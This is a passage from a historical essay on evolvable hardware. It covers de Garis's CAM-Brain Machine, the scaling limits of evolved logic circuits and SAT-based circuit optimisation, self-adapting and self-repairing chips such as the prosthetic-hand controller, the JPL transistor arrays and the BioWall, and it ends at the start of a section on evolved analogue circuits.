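All the later totals were capacities, calculated by multiplying the number of modules that would fit in memory by the maximum number of neurons in each. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, a magazine article about Korkin's firm, reports that the 74.5 million neurons earned the machine a place in the 2001 Guinness Book of World Records as the "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain". At that point nobody had yet designed the brain that was to fill the memory.

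### Half an hour of human thought per module

To fill it, people had to decide what each module should do, choose its inputs, draw up its target output and fitness measure, and specify its connections to other modules. De Garis and his co-authors assumed that this would take half an hour per module. Readers can check their staffing estimates by assuming that one person works 2,000 hours a year.

| Modules | Human work at 30 minutes each | People needed to finish in two years | The designers' estimate |
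|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 16,000 hours | 4 | 4 (1998) |
| 64,000 | 32,000 hours | 8 | 16 (2000) |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 hours | 125 | 120 (1998); 250 (2000) |

The 1998 estimates match the arithmetic, but those in de Garis and Korkin's article are twice as high as its assumptions require. Sixteen people would each have had only 2,000 hours of work over two years, so de Garis and Korkin may have expected the staff to spend half their time on other things, or may have allowed an hour per module without saying so.

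The machine would take less than 18 hours to evolve 64,000 modules at one second each, but people would need 32,000 hours to think about them at 30 minutes each. With the old CAM-8, a module took up to 69 minutes of searching and 30 minutes of thought, or up to 99 minutes in all if the person and the computer took turns. Even an instant search would leave the 30 minutes of thought, so the whole job could become at most 3.3 times faster. De Garis and colleagues predicted that the bottleneck would become "human creativity lag".

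The estimate of half an hour was also a guess, made before anyone had used the machine, and their own examples suggest it was optimistic. For a module that a control signal could switch between high and low activity, they describe the fitness formula they "finally settled upon", in which a difference in the right direction counted 100 times as much as one in the wrong direction. In the test with five alternating blocks, a correct bit was worth 12 points in the first block and only 1 in the last, so that evolution would get the early output right first. They also warned that not all modules evolve as hoped. Each failure would mean more work for the person who had set the goal. Thompson, too, had needed failed experiments to find a score that worked.

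Some goals were hard to express at all. *Building Artificial Brains* (McLennan, 1999), a student paper on the project, lists the behaviours planned for the kitten, including pouncing, meowing with various emotions and showing a short attention span. It is not obvious what curve a module should output to show a short attention span. Ben Goertzel made the same objection to the machine's fitness criterion in general. McLennan also saw a contradiction in relying on evolution because a network of 1,000 neurons was too complicated for people to design, while expecting people to design the connections among 32,000 such networks.

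The kitten's movements posed a different problem. Whether a set of motor commands makes a kitten walk depends on its body, and the 72 chips contained no model of one. Testing tens of thousands of candidates on a real robot would have taken far too long. The group used commercial simulation software on an ordinary PC instead, but according to McLennan this was also too slow for the full design, which had more than 20 motors. They replaced the kitten with a simpler figure made of blocks and wrote approximate starting values by hand. By March 1999 the block kitten could walk, bow and stretch. De Garis and Korkin planned to use movements evolved in the simulator as target curves for the CAM-Brain Machine, so for these movements the machine would only have reproduced what the slower simulator search had already found. They expected most of the modules to do other work, such as vision, hearing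 and decision-making, for which the machine's speed would have been more useful.

### Why the project stopped

De Garis left ATR in February 2000 for Starlab, a private research institute in Brussels, which bought a CAM-Brain Machine for about half a million dollars. Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001. *The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002), a mailing-list post by the writer Damien Broderick, reproduces de Garis's account of the period in between. He says that the machine arrived in the summer of 2000 in a building with poor air conditioning, and that switching it on often cut off the power. It worked properly once Starlab had moved to a larger building. By then, he says, the chief executive seemed to have written it off and had not paid the full price. An unnamed colleague who had designed the hardware eventually switched the machine off over the internet. De Garis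 hoped a loan would settle the bill, but Starlab went bankrupt first. He saw the machine run for about a month in total.

De Garis, who had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab, is giving one side of a bitter quarrel, and the others involved may remember it differently. He also makes at least one error, dating the move to the larger building to November 2001, five months after the bankruptcy, when he presumably meant November 2000. Other sources support parts of his story. In *Hugo de Garis*, a profile written while de Garis was still at Starlab, Goertzel mentions "serious funding problems" and says that Starlab paid de Garis's salary without giving the project the backing it required. Korkin and ATR's Andrzej Buller were among de Garis's co-authors on *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (De Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001), which presented results from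 the hardware, so the claim that the machine worked does not rest on his word alone.

The supply of chips was a separate problem. De Garis and Korkin had obtained theirs before stocks of Xilinx's discontinued XC6200 family ran out. Goertzel wrote that Genobyte could build only a few more machines to the same design, although similar chips could replace the missing ones if there were enough customers. The shortage did not stop the four existing machines. One was in Japan, two were in Europe and Korkin had the fourth. De Garis supposed in 2002 that most of them were unused. At least one other group was still interested in the machine in 2003, when Eeckhaut and Van Campenhout published *Handcrafting pulsed neural networks for the CAM-brain machine*, about designing by hand the kind of network that the machine was supposed to evolve.

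Starlab's collapse does not show whether 64,000 evolved modules would have worked together as a brain, because nobody got far enough to try. The 2001 papers were still about single modules, and described evolving these adequately as essential before anyone could build a brain from them. The work stopped at that stage for lack of money. The plan had also required human labour from the start, and still would have if Starlab had survived. The first brain needed a manageable 16 person-years, but the labour grew in direct proportion to the number of modules, and faster chips would not reduce it.

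De Garis expected faster chips to make the idea workable, and wrote in 2002 that he would have had to build a new machine every five years anyway. He had also begun to work on quantum algorithms. He believed they could score every possible genome at once, which would make evolution unnecessary, but a person would still have had to define the score.

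## Why evolved logic circuits stayed small, and what later enlarged them

The modules for de Garis's brain only had to follow a target curve roughly, but a circuit that does arithmetic must give the right answer for every possible input. The rules of arithmetic supply those answers, so researchers who evolved such circuits did not need half an hour of thought to set each goal. The work was slow because they had to test each candidate on many cases and try many candidates before one passed. Both numbers grew so fast with the size of the circuit that evolved logic circuits remained tiny by industrial standards until about 2011.

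### Testing every case

A binary multiplier takes two numbers of n bits each and outputs their product. It has 2n input wires, so there are 2^(2n) possible inputs, and an exact test tries all of them. Adding one bit to each number multiplies the number of cases by four.

| Bits in each number | Input wires | Cases in an exact test | Passes at 64 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 4 |
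| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 8 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | about 67 million |
| 32 | 64 | about 18 quintillion | about 290 quadrillion |

The last column assumes a common programming trick in which a 64-bit processor simulates a circuit's response to 64 cases in one pass. Because 64 is 2^6, this offsets the extra cases from only six input wires, or three bits in each number.

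Testing only a sample of the cases does not work for exact logic, although it would take much less computation. Vasicek (2018), in *Bridging the Gap Between Evolvable Hardware and Industry Using Cartesian Genetic Programming*, a chapter in the same book as Haddow and Tyrrell's, warns that omitting even one case creates a high chance of evolving a completely different circuit. For example, a 4-bit multiplier has eight output wires, so if the test omits one of the 256 cases, a circuit can produce any of 2^8, or 256, outputs for that case without losing points. This means 256 different functions can get a perfect score, and only one of them is multiplication.

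Sampling does suit tasks where a good approximation is enough, such as filtering images or controlling a robot, and engineers can check the winner afterwards on new inputs. Lukáš Sekanina, in *Evolvable Hardware*, also describes special cases where a perfect test takes little computation. If a circuit consists only of adders, subtractors and shifts and multiplies its input by fixed constants, a single input is enough to test it. Researchers also evolved circuits with more than a million gates for use as benchmarks. These circuits did not have to compute any particular function. Researchers scored them on how easily they could be tested for faults, which a program can work out from the wiring. The difficulty was therefore in making a large circuit compute a specified function exactly, rather than in size itself.

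### Cartesian genetic programming

Much of this research used Cartesian genetic programming, a method that Julian Miller introduced in 2000 and had developed from earlier work on evolving digital circuits. Its genome is a list of integers that describes a grid of logic gates, and a program usually scores the circuit in simulation. For each gate, one integer selects a function such as AND, and the others give the sources of its inputs. A gate can receive signals only from the circuit's inputs or from gates in earlier columns, which rules out feedback loops like those in Thompson's circuit. One more integer for each output wire says which gate supplies it. The length of the genome is:

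length = c × r × (a + 1) + m

Here c and r are the numbers of columns and rows, a is the number of inputs per gate and m is the number of output wires. A grid of 100 two-input gates with eight outputs needs 308 integers. Any gates with no path to an output remain in the genome but do not count as part of the circuit, so genomes of the same length can describe circuits of different sizes.

The algorithm keeps one parent, makes one or more mutated copies of it, and chooses the best of the group as the next parent. It usually does not use crossover. If a copy ties with the parent, the copy replaces it, so the genome can drift through changes that do not affect the score.

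The usual fitness function counts correct output bits over every input combination. A 4-bit multiplier has 256 input combinations and eight outputs, so it can score up to 2,048, and a circuit that scores 2,047 is still wrong. Once a circuit reaches the maximum, the program adds a point for every unused gate, so the search then favors smaller circuits.

### From four bits to five

The number of candidates rose even faster than the number of test cases. *Generalized Disjunction Decomposition for Evolvable Hardware* (Stomeo, Kalganova and Lambert, 2006) cites a 3-bit multiplier of 26 gates that took 3 million generations to evolve and a 4-bit multiplier that took 643 million. Going from four bits to five roughly doubles the number of gates and quadruples the time to test each candidate. By Vasicek's account, it also takes more than 170 times as many candidates, so the total work rises at least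 680-fold.

In 2014 a program running on 60 computers took four hours to produce one 5-bit multiplier, according to *Semantically-Oriented Mutation Operator in Cartesian Genetic Programming for Evolutionary Circuit Design* (Hodan, Mrazek and Vasicek, 2020). Better-optimized software has done the same job in an average of about six seconds on one desktop processor. But the 2020 paper reported that a 5-bit multiplier was still the largest anyone had evolved from scratch.

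Yao and Higuchi had warned in their 1999 review against relying on faster hardware here. When the work grows exponentially, a given speedup adds only a fixed amount to the size of problem that can be solved. A computer 1,000 times faster could test multipliers with about five more bits in the same time, because each extra bit quadruples the test cases and 4^5 is 1,024. If each extra bit also required 170 times as many candidates, the same computer would gain only about one bit. Yao and Higuchi added that nobody had proved that evolutionary search takes exponential time. The growth in test cases can be calculated exactly, but the growth in candidates has only been observed in a few small circuits. Vasicek points out that the number of correct circuits might grow along with the number of possible ones, which would make larger problems easier than they look.

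### Attempts to simplify the search

One way to shorten the search was to evolve circuits from larger building blocks, such as adders and comparators, instead of single gates. Vasicek counts an image filter with 25 inputs among the most complex results. The filter had more than 1,500 gates when translated into ordinary logic, but the search had handled far fewer parts. However, people had to choose blocks that suited the problem.

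Other researchers divided the circuit into parts. Jim Torresen's divide-and-conquer method could evolve complete circuits with ten inputs, but Stomeo and colleagues considered it hard to automate because somebody had to define the fitness function for the early stages. A more mechanical approach is to fix one of the ten inputs at 0 and then at 1, which leaves two nine-input problems. A program can evolve a circuit for each and use the tenth input to select between their outputs. The two problems together still have 1,024 cases, 512 each, but each search is much smaller.

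Stomeo and colleagues used a more general method of this kind to produce a 6-bit multiplier, a 14-input circuit from a standard benchmark set, and a 17-input parity circuit, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. They wrote that the method broke through the "scalability barrier", but that the circuits still had a high number of gates compared with hand designs. This may be partly because parts that evolve separately cannot share gates. *On evolution of relatively large combinational logic circuits* compared this method with two others and judged that none of the strategies then available completely solved the problem.

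A genome can also contain instructions for growing a circuit, so that a short genome produces a large circuit with repeated parts. The CAM-Brain Machine grew its networks too, but its genome was no shorter because it had bits for every cell. Gordon and Bentley (2005), in *Development Brings Scalability to Hardware Evolution*, tried the idea on adders and parity circuits, and Stomeo and colleagues credit Gordon with a 12-input parity circuit. These are favourable tests, because engineers can build both kinds of circuit by repeating one small unit. Timmis, Amos and colleagues, in *Going Back to our Roots*, estimated that genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, was useful only for programs equivalent to about 50 to 250 lines of code. They expected progress to stall unless the field adopted a growth process closer to biology.

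Some algorithms let evolution turn a useful group of gates into a module that it could copy and reuse like a single gate. James Walker and Miller added this ability to Cartesian genetic programming in 2004. This approach required less human guidance than the other methods. Sekanina notes that for those, people had to supply the building blocks, the division into parts or the rules of growth.

None of these methods produced evolved circuits close to the size of industrial ones. According to Vasicek, the most complex logic circuit evolved directly from gates in the field's first two decades had a few dozen gates and about 20 inputs. A set of industrial benchmark circuits in use since 1985 included one with 3,512 gates and others with up to 207 inputs. By 2005, the benchmarks had reached 900,000 gates.

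### Replacing the test with a proof

In 2011 Vasicek and Sekanina, of Brno University of Technology, instead started with a circuit that already worked and used evolution only to make it smaller. A candidate was acceptable only if it computed the same function as its parent, and a program called an equivalence checker could test this without going through the inputs one by one. Chip designers already used equivalence checkers to confirm that a revised circuit did the same job as the original.

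The program feeds the same inputs to the parent and the candidate and compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. It then converts the combined circuit into a logical formula that is true only for an input on which the parent and candidate disagree. A SAT solver either finds such an input or proves that none exists. If it finds one, the candidate is wrong and the program discards it. Otherwise, the candidate is correct for every input, and the program scores it by its number of gates.

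Suppose the parent computes (a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b), which takes four gates. One mutation connects the output directly to input a. The parent's output equals a whatever b is, so the solver proves that the two circuits always give the same output, and all four gates become unnecessary. Another mutation connects the output to b. The solver finds that the circuits give different outputs when a is 1 and b is 0, so the evolutionary algorithm rejects the candidate.

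Evolution also makes the check easier. A mutation changes only a few numbers in the genome, so the candidate is mostly identical to its parent. The program works out which gates and outputs the change could affect and includes only those in the formula. The hardest formulas can still take exponential time to solve, but most in these experiments were manageable. Vasicek and Sekanina removed an average of 37.8 per cent of the gates from benchmark circuits with 67 to 1,408 gates and 22 to 128 inputs.

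### Circuits with thousands of gates

Vasicek (2015), in *Cartesian GP in Optimization of Combinational Circuits with Hundreds of Inputs*, made the check faster by simulating each candidate on some random inputs first. A single wrong output proves that a candidate is wrong, so the program can reject it without using the solver. Correct outputs on a sample prove nothing, and only the solver can accept a candidate. Because of this division of work, sampling became useful without letting wrong circuits through. The speed-up is:

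gain = 1 / (t_sim / t_sat + σ)

Here t_sim and t_sat are the times the simulator and the solver take to check a candidate, and σ is the share of candidates the simulator lets through. If the simulator is 100 times faster than the solver and lets 10 per cent through, the gain is 1 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about ninefold. If it lets half through, the gain is less than twofold, however fast the simulator is.

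Vasicek tested the method on 100 circuits, half of which had more than 50 inputs and more than 1,000 gates. The largest, a controller for an audio chip, had 16,158 gates and 2,176 inputs, so testing it exhaustively would require 2^2,176 cases. ABC, a standard academic design program, had already optimized all 100 circuits. After 15 minutes, evolution had removed another 34 per cent of the gates on average, compared with 21 per cent when it used the solver alone. The speed-up was more than 5.28-fold for half of the circuits and more than 30-fold for a few. Five circuits had almost no speed-up because random inputs rarely revealed errors.

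Even the smallest of these circuits had more than 100 gates, and the largest had hundreds of times as many as the earlier record of a few dozen. The increase came from a better evaluator, not from the evolutionary algorithm, which Vasicek used in its standard version with the settings recommended in the literature. The evaluator was based on techniques that other engineers had developed for checking chips, and no evolved circuit contributed to it.

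The search remained wasteful. Only about 0.5 per cent of candidates computed the right function, and for half of the circuits, fewer than one candidate in 14,000 was an improvement. Vasicek later wrote that about 99.5 per cent of the runtime was spent on invalid candidates, though this is exact only if a wrong candidate takes as long to check as a correct one.

The most efficient population had only two members, a parent and one copy. Vasicek took this as a sign that random mutation was the weak point, and wanted to replace "blind random changes" with mutations that drew on knowledge of circuits. Hodan and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with a mutation operator that accounts for how a change affects the circuit's function.

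### Shrinking a circuit or designing one

Critics objected that the method optimizes designs rather than creating them, because it has to start from a working circuit. Vasicek replied that conventional design software also starts from a complete but inefficient description of the circuit, supplied by a designer, and improves it. Evolution can start from the same description, so the requirement adds no work for the engineer.

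The reply is convincing for anyone who wants smaller circuits, but it does not support the hope that evolution would design circuits too complex for people, since a person must first have described one that works. The method also depends on its starting point because a SAT solver reports only whether a circuit is correct, so it cannot distinguish a nearly correct circuit from a random one. Thompson's first attempts at the tone discriminator had failed for lack of partial credit, and a search for a multiplier from random gates would fail with this evaluator for the same reason.

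Vasicek and Sekanina therefore used another tool, the binary decision diagram, to evolve circuits from scratch. Each diagram represents a function as a branching chart that tests one input at a time, with branches merged where they continue identically. A program can compare a candidate circuit's diagram with the specification's and count the input combinations on which they differ, without listing them. This takes a few milliseconds even with more than 40 inputs, and it allows partly correct candidates to receive partial credit again. For circuits with 23 to 41 inputs, the method was between ten thousand and ten million times faster than standard testing.

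They tried to evolve 16 circuits and succeeded with 12, each in three hours or less. The evolved circuits had on average 48.7 per cent fewer gates than those from conventional software, and one 28-input circuit had 57 per cent fewer. But the most complex had only about 155 gates, so the largest circuits evolved from scratch were still much smaller than the largest that had been optimized. Diagrams also become unmanageably large for some functions, and multiplication is the best-known example.

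Faster evaluation exposed problems in the search that were unrelated to testing time. Evolution found the 28-input circuit but failed on a 23-input one that had fewer gates and took about as long to score, and Vasicek could not explain why. It also failed on the 30-input parity circuit, which an engineer can build from a chain of 29 XOR gates. A candidate that combines 29 of the inputs correctly but ignores the last one is wrong whenever that input is 1, which is half of the time. A circuit that always outputs 0 is also wrong half of the time, so building the chain does not improve the fitness score until the final gate is in place. A circuit that is wrong in only one case scores almost perfectly, but it needs more gates than the correct circuit.

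### Why the hardware industry was not convinced

Removing XOR gates would avoid the parity trap, but they are the main reason evolution can beat conventional software. Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware* that traditional methods are best at producing circuits in which AND gates feed into an OR gate. In that form, an XOR takes five gates: two NOTs, two ANDs and an OR. Evolution isn't biased toward this form and uses XOR gates where they help. But an XOR gate usually needs more transistors than an AND or OR gate, so cutting the number of gates by a third saves less than a third of the silicon.

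Vasicek criticized his own field for optimizing little except the number of gates, although chip designers also care about power consumption and delay, the time a signal takes to pass through the circuit. A circuit with fewer gates is not necessarily faster, so it would not necessarily speed up the search that produced it. Designers also objected to the randomness of evolution. Conventional software applies a fixed series of transformations and gives some assurance of a decent result after a certain number of steps, while an evolutionary run may find a large improvement or almost nothing.

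Vasicek saw the best prospects in approximate computing, which accepts small errors in return for smaller circuits. A 2-bit multiplier, for example, needs its fourth output wire only for 3 × 3, because 9 is the only product above 7. If an output of 7 is acceptable in that case, the engineer can remove the fourth wire and the gates that serve it, and the other 15 answers remain correct. Such a circuit would fail as an exact multiplier, but it may be what the engineer wants if the worst or average error stays within a set limit.

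Approximate circuit design suits evolution well, because evolution produces partly correct circuits along the way. Conventional design software has less of an advantage here, since it is built to preserve a function exactly and has no ideal approximate circuit to start from. By 2018, according to Vasicek, the hardware community seemed to accept evolutionary methods for this purpose while remaining sceptical of them elsewhere.

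## Chips that adjusted or repaired themselves

The evolved circuits described so far were meant as finished products. Adaptive hardware can restart the search after a device is in service, so it comes closer to a machine that modifies itself. In their 1999 review, Yao and Higuchi reported no true case of adaptive hardware.

Evolution is awkward to run inside a working device because most random changes make a circuit worse. On a laboratory bench, a bad candidate circuit wastes only the time spent testing it, but one that controls a motor can wreck the motor. Some candidates can even destroy the chip. Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel widened the metal lines at critical points of their chip and added four diodes to measure its temperature, in case an evolved circuit drew too much current (*Intrinsic Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using a CMOS FPTA Chip*, 2003).

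A device that adapts can also lose abilities it had before. If it scores candidates only on a new task, it may select one that performs worse on the old task, so it has to keep testing both. In the field, it must measure its own performance without the engineers and instruments available in a laboratory.

The systems that came closest to adapting while in use avoided these problems by limiting what could change and by restoring or tuning only functions that people had specified. None altered its own search method, its fitness function or the hardware it ran on.

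| System | What could change | What started a change | What scored the result | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosthetic-hand chip (Japan) | switches in a small logic array | the user, after wrong movements | agreement with examples the user had recorded | the six movements and the coding of muscle signals |
| Clock-timing adjustment (Japan) | delays in the clock lines | the maker, after manufacture | the chip's function tests | the circuit's logic |
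| Transistor arrays (Jet Propulsion Laboratory) | connections between transistors | researchers, after causing damage | distance from a target output | the target and the stock of transistors |
| Embryonics machines (Lausanne) | which unit did which job | a built-in fault detector | nothing, because a stored plan set the result | the plan and the repair rules |

### A prosthetic hand that learned from its user

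Higuchi's own group was working on adaptive hardware when the review appeared. Its best-known project was a controller for a myoelectric hand, a prosthesis that responds to electrical signals from the muscles left in the user's forearm. These signals differ between people and change with tiredness and skin condition. A user normally needed almost a month of training to control a hand with several movements. Kajitani, Hoshino and colleagues wanted the hand to adapt to the user instead (*An Evolvable Hardware Chip and Its Application as a Multi-Function Prosthetic Hand*, 1999).

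Their chip contained a logic array in which each row combined some of the inputs with AND and each output combined some of the rows with OR. It also contained the circuits that ran the genetic algorithm, since a prosthetic hand should weigh less than 700 grams and has no room for a separate computer. To train it, the user thought of one of six movements, such as closing the hand, tensed the remaining muscles and pressed a key for that movement, which recorded ten examples. A candidate's fitness was the share of the recorded examples for which it gave the right output.

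The researchers also reduced how much the search had to find by chance. When a candidate got an example wrong, the algorithm sometimes replaced part of the candidate's bit string with a segment built from that example.

Three people took part in the experiment. After five minutes of evolution on 60 examples, the circuits produced the intended movement 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. The users then recorded 30 more examples, ten for each of the three movements with the lowest scores. Another five minutes of evolution on all 90 examples raised the average to 81 per cent, and the score for opening the hand rose from 36 to 84 per cent.

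Keeping the first 60 examples in the test protected the movements that already worked, but made the test 50% longer. The algorithm tried candidates on recorded signals rather than on the moving hand, so bad ones did no harm. But the user had to notice that the hand was going wrong and label the new examples, and this is the part of evaluation that a self-adapting device would most need to do alone.

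All these results came from a simulation on an ordinary PC, because the researchers were still debugging the chip. Other researchers' neural networks had reached 81.5 per cent, so evolution offered no gain in accuracy. Kajitani and colleagues justified their chip by arguing that neural networks took up too much space.

Accuracy improved considerably over the next few years, mainly because researchers changed the formula that converted muscle signals into bits before they reached the evolved circuit. *Improvement of Myoelectric Pattern Classification Rate with µ-Law Quantization* (Kajitani, Otsu and Higuchi, 2003) reported 97.8 per cent accuracy for an experienced user, up from 82.3, and between 74 and 89 per cent for four beginners. The old formula had compressed weak signals into a narrow range. In one set of measurements, it gave 41 readings from three different movements the same bit pattern,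 and no circuit can tell identical inputs apart. Evolution could rearrange only the logic that followed the conversion, so people had to find and correct the fault.

By then the hand was in clinical testing. The researchers expected amputees to reach the higher accuracy through rehabilitation training, which the chip was originally meant to reduce. In *Classification of Electromyographic Signals*, Kaufmann, Glette and colleagues later tested two evolvable-hardware methods against four conventional ones because they thought nobody had yet compared them sufficiently.

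### Tuning a chip's clock after manufacture

The same Japanese group used evolution for a much narrower job, adjusting when the clock signal reaches different parts of a chip. At each tick, the parts store their results and pass them on. Small manufacturing variations make the tick reach some parts earlier than others, and a part that receives it too early stores an unfinished result.

Suppose a signal passes through two stages, the first of which takes 1.1 nanoseconds and the second 0.9. If every register receives its clock tick at the same moment, the ticks must be at least 1.1 nanoseconds apart. If the register between the two stages receives its tick 0.1 nanoseconds late, the first stage has 1.1 nanoseconds and the second 0.9, so the whole chip can run with a tick every nanosecond. A real chip has many such paths, and the best delays differ from one copy of the chip to the next.

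The engineers therefore added adjustable delays to the clock lines. A few bits in a register set each delay, and together these bits served as the genome. Adjustment software loaded different settings into the finished chip and kept those that let it pass its tests. AIST (2003), the national research institute where the group then worked, reported that the adjustment took less than a second and raised the clock frequency by up to 25 per cent. The two test circuits were a multiplier and a generator of memory test patterns, both designed to run at a billion clock cycles a second.

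The adjustment also allowed the chips to work at 0.8 volts instead of 1.2, which cut their power consumption by 54 per cent. The power a circuit uses in switching varies with the square of the voltage, so one would expect a cut of about 56 per cent. Lower voltage normally upsets a chip's timing, but the new delays corrected it. The group later built an image-processing chip with 1,031 adjustable delays, which increased its area by 5 per cent and reduced its power consumption by more than 15 per cent.

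Evolution was used here because individual chips differ, which had also made Thompson's tone discriminator unreliable. The clock search was short enough to run separately for each chip, whereas Thompson's circuit had needed about seven hours to adapt to a new corner of the same chip. The search was fast because it changed only a limited set of delays in a circuit that engineers had already designed, and each test took very little time.

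The tests were too lenient, however. The algorithm settled on timings that only just passed, so some adjusted chips worked less accurately than they should have. Susa, Murakawa and colleagues revised the method in *Post-fabrication Clock-timing Adjustment for Digital LSIs Ensuring Operational Timing Margins* so that the chosen timings left room for changes in operating conditions. In simulations based on a practical circuit, more chips met their specification while keeping this safety margin. The algorithm could not detect that its own test was inadequate. The method improved chips by tuning them after manufacture, but they did not adapt in use.

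### Re-evolving circuits after faults, heat and radiation

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wanted circuits that could recover in flight. After launch, radiation, temperature and ageing change a spacecraft's electronics, so engineers on the ground no longer have an accurate model on which to test a new design. *Evolvable Hardware for Autonomous Systems*, a tutorial on this work (Stoica, 2005), gives this as the main reason for evolving circuits on the spacecraft.

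The laboratory designed its own chips for the purpose, called field-programmable transistor arrays. The largest had 64 cells, each with 14 transistors and 44 switches to connect them. Haddow and Tyrrell note that no combination of switch settings could damage it, which removed one of the dangers of testing random circuits. A separate processor on the same board ran the evolutionary algorithm. It applied an input signal, sampled the circuit's output at n points and calculated:

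fitness = − Σᵢ wᵢ × | Rᵢ − Tᵢ |

Here Rᵢ is the measured output at point i, Tᵢ is the output the engineers want, and wᵢ is the weight they give to that point. A perfect circuit scores zero. In one experiment the board evolved a rectifier, which lets through only one half of an alternating wave, after testing 8,200 circuits in about eight seconds, whereas Thompson's test tones took five seconds for each circuit.

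The repair experiments used the same procedure. One circuit converted a four-bit number into one of 16 voltages. Evolution controlled 12 of its 20 cells, and the other eight held a simpler converter that had evolved earlier and a human-designed amplifier. The researchers disabled two cells by opening all their switches, which distorted the output. According to Haddow and Tyrrell, evolution restored the output in 30 generations. In another test, a multiplier with six faults recovered in 20 generations.

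Heat and radiation damage every part of a chip at once, so there may be no healthy cells to switch to. Evolution then has to find an arrangement in which the altered transistors still give the right result. Stoica describes a NOR gate (whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 0) that failed at 326 °C and that evolution restored at 329 °C. The team also exposed chips to an electron beam, up to a total dose of 250,000 rads, at which evolution recovered a switch, a rectifier, a logic gate and the four-bit converter. At 175,000 rads, the converter's repaired output was recorded 22 minutes after its damaged output.

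These recoveries are the best evidence that evolution can repair hardware in ways nobody has planned. But they were demonstrations on very small circuits, and the researchers had caused the damage and knew when it had happened. In April 2004, NASA Tech Briefs described how a device might repair itself without the researchers' help. It would restart evolution when its error rose above a set threshold and stop when the error fell below it. To measure the error, the device would need test signals, a record of the correct response, and working parts to compare the circuit's response with that record. Radiation could damage those parts as well as the circuit under test.

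Repairing a circuit for one condition also tended to impair its performance in another. An AND gate that evolved at 240 °C got worse as the chip cooled. Stoica called such circuits "point solutions" and concluded that they required continuous monitoring and further evolution. The article in NASA Tech Briefs suggested evolving several circuits, each for a small part of the temperature range. The device would then not have to evolve a new circuit when it cooled, but somebody would have to decide in advance which conditions to cover.

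One logic gate gave correct outputs over a few microseconds but wrong ones over several seconds, because its test had ended before the circuit settled. Other candidates benefited from electric charge that the previous circuit had left on the chip. An engineer would take for granted that a logic gate must work on both timescales, whatever was on the chip before, but the test had to include every such assumption. Stoica wrote that designing the evolutionary process "may be harder than doing the design directly", though it made autonomy possible. The tutorial also recommends letting mutation and crossover rates vary during a run, which would tune two numbers in the search by a rule that people had written.

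Langeheine and colleagues measured how often such a search succeeds by running it 100 times for each of six kinds of logic gate on the Heidelberg chip. Each run took about half an hour and had 25 transistor cells available. Evolution often found good NAND and NOR gates, which need only four transistors in a textbook design. It found AND and OR gates, which need six, much less often, and no run produced a perfect XOR or XNOR gate, which need ten. Most of the evolved circuits worked about as well on a second chip, an improvement on Thompson's results.

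Flexible hardware was also larger and slower than fixed hardware. Each cell of the Heidelberg chip took up 40,000 square micrometres, whereas the transistors it could imitate would have taken up 20 to 200, and its circuits were roughly 100 times slower than fixed ones. Langeheine and colleagues judged that neither their own project nor the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's had yet found a circuit of interesting complexity that matched industry standards.

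### Repair from a stored plan

Researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne made repair faster and more predictable by doing without a search. Their Embryonics project (short for embryonic electronics) was based partly on the way an animal's body develops. Each cell stored the plan of the whole machine, which the researchers called its genome, and carried out only the part that applied to its position. Any spare cell could therefore take over from any other.

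The largest demonstration was the BioWall, which *Biology Goes Digital* (Tempesti and Teuscher, 2003) describes as both a research instrument and a work of art. The team built 5,700 units, each with an FPGA, a small display and a touch-sensitive surface, and put 3,200 of them on show in a museum. Visitors could press a unit to create a fault in it and watch the machine recover.

One program made the wall count seconds using four cells, two active and two spare. Each cell was a block of 500 units that included two columns of spares. When a unit failed, its job moved to the unit on its right, whose own job moved right in turn, and so on to the nearest spare column. A cell could survive 50 faults this way if no more than one fell on the same line between two spare columns. If two did, the cell shut down and a spare cell to its right replaced it. The counter still showed the correct time after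 the repair.

The repair needed no fitness function, because the machine already held the correct design and only had to put it on working units. This made repair almost instantaneous, whereas the transistor arrays needed many generations of tests. But it could handle only the faults its designers had planned for, and only while spares remained. The full clock, called the BioWatch, had six active cells and two spare ones of 400 units each. Counting the spare columns as well, about a third of its 3,200 units did nothing until something failed. In *BioWatch*, Stauffer, Mange and colleagues present self-repair as a property copied from living things, but engineers wrote the clock's genome, whereas an animal's genome is a product of evolution.

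The BioWall could also run evolution. In a two-dimensional version of the Firefly machine, 3,200 cells evolved rules for flashing in unison using only local information. Another program displayed small loops, and when a visitor touched one, it copied itself in one of four directions. Tempesti and Teuscher present evolution, self-copying and self-repair as separate applications, and the wall never evolved a better way to repair or copy itself.

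A European project called POEtic set out to combine these abilities on a purpose-built chip. In *A POEtic Architecture for Bio-Inspired Hardware*, Tempesti, Roggen and colleagues complained that building such systems had been "more a matter of artistry than of method", partly because there was no standard platform. The chip had one layer of small logic elements, which users could group into cells, and a second layer that could create new connections between cells while the chip was running. RISA, a related design, gave each section of FPGA a small adjacent processor that could rewrite that section's configuration. Haddow and Tyrrell compare this processor to the nucleus of a living cell. Both designs made it easier for a chip to reconfigure itself, but people still had to supply the program that determined the new configuration.

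Working hardware also did not establish whether the approach was worthwhile. In *A novel platform for complex bio-inspired architectures*, Tempesti, Vannel and colleagues argued that cellular machines would show useful properties only when they were large enough to be difficult to design by conventional methods. A clock that counts hours, minutes and seconds is far smaller than that, even if it runs on many chips.

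## Where evolved designs succeeded: analogue circuits and a spacecraft antenna

The field's best results were fixed designs that programs evolved in simulation for products whose behaviour simulators could predict well. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, evolved many of these designs for analogue circuits, which use continuously varying voltages instead of 0s and 1s. A NASA team evolved a radio antenna that went into space in 2006.

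Most analogue circuit design had proved difficult to automate. An engineer must choose a circuit's topology (its components and how they connect) and its sizing (each component's value), and experts mostly did both by hand, relying on experience. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues used a single method to produce both the topology and the sizing for six kinds of circuit.

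### Growing a circuit from a wire

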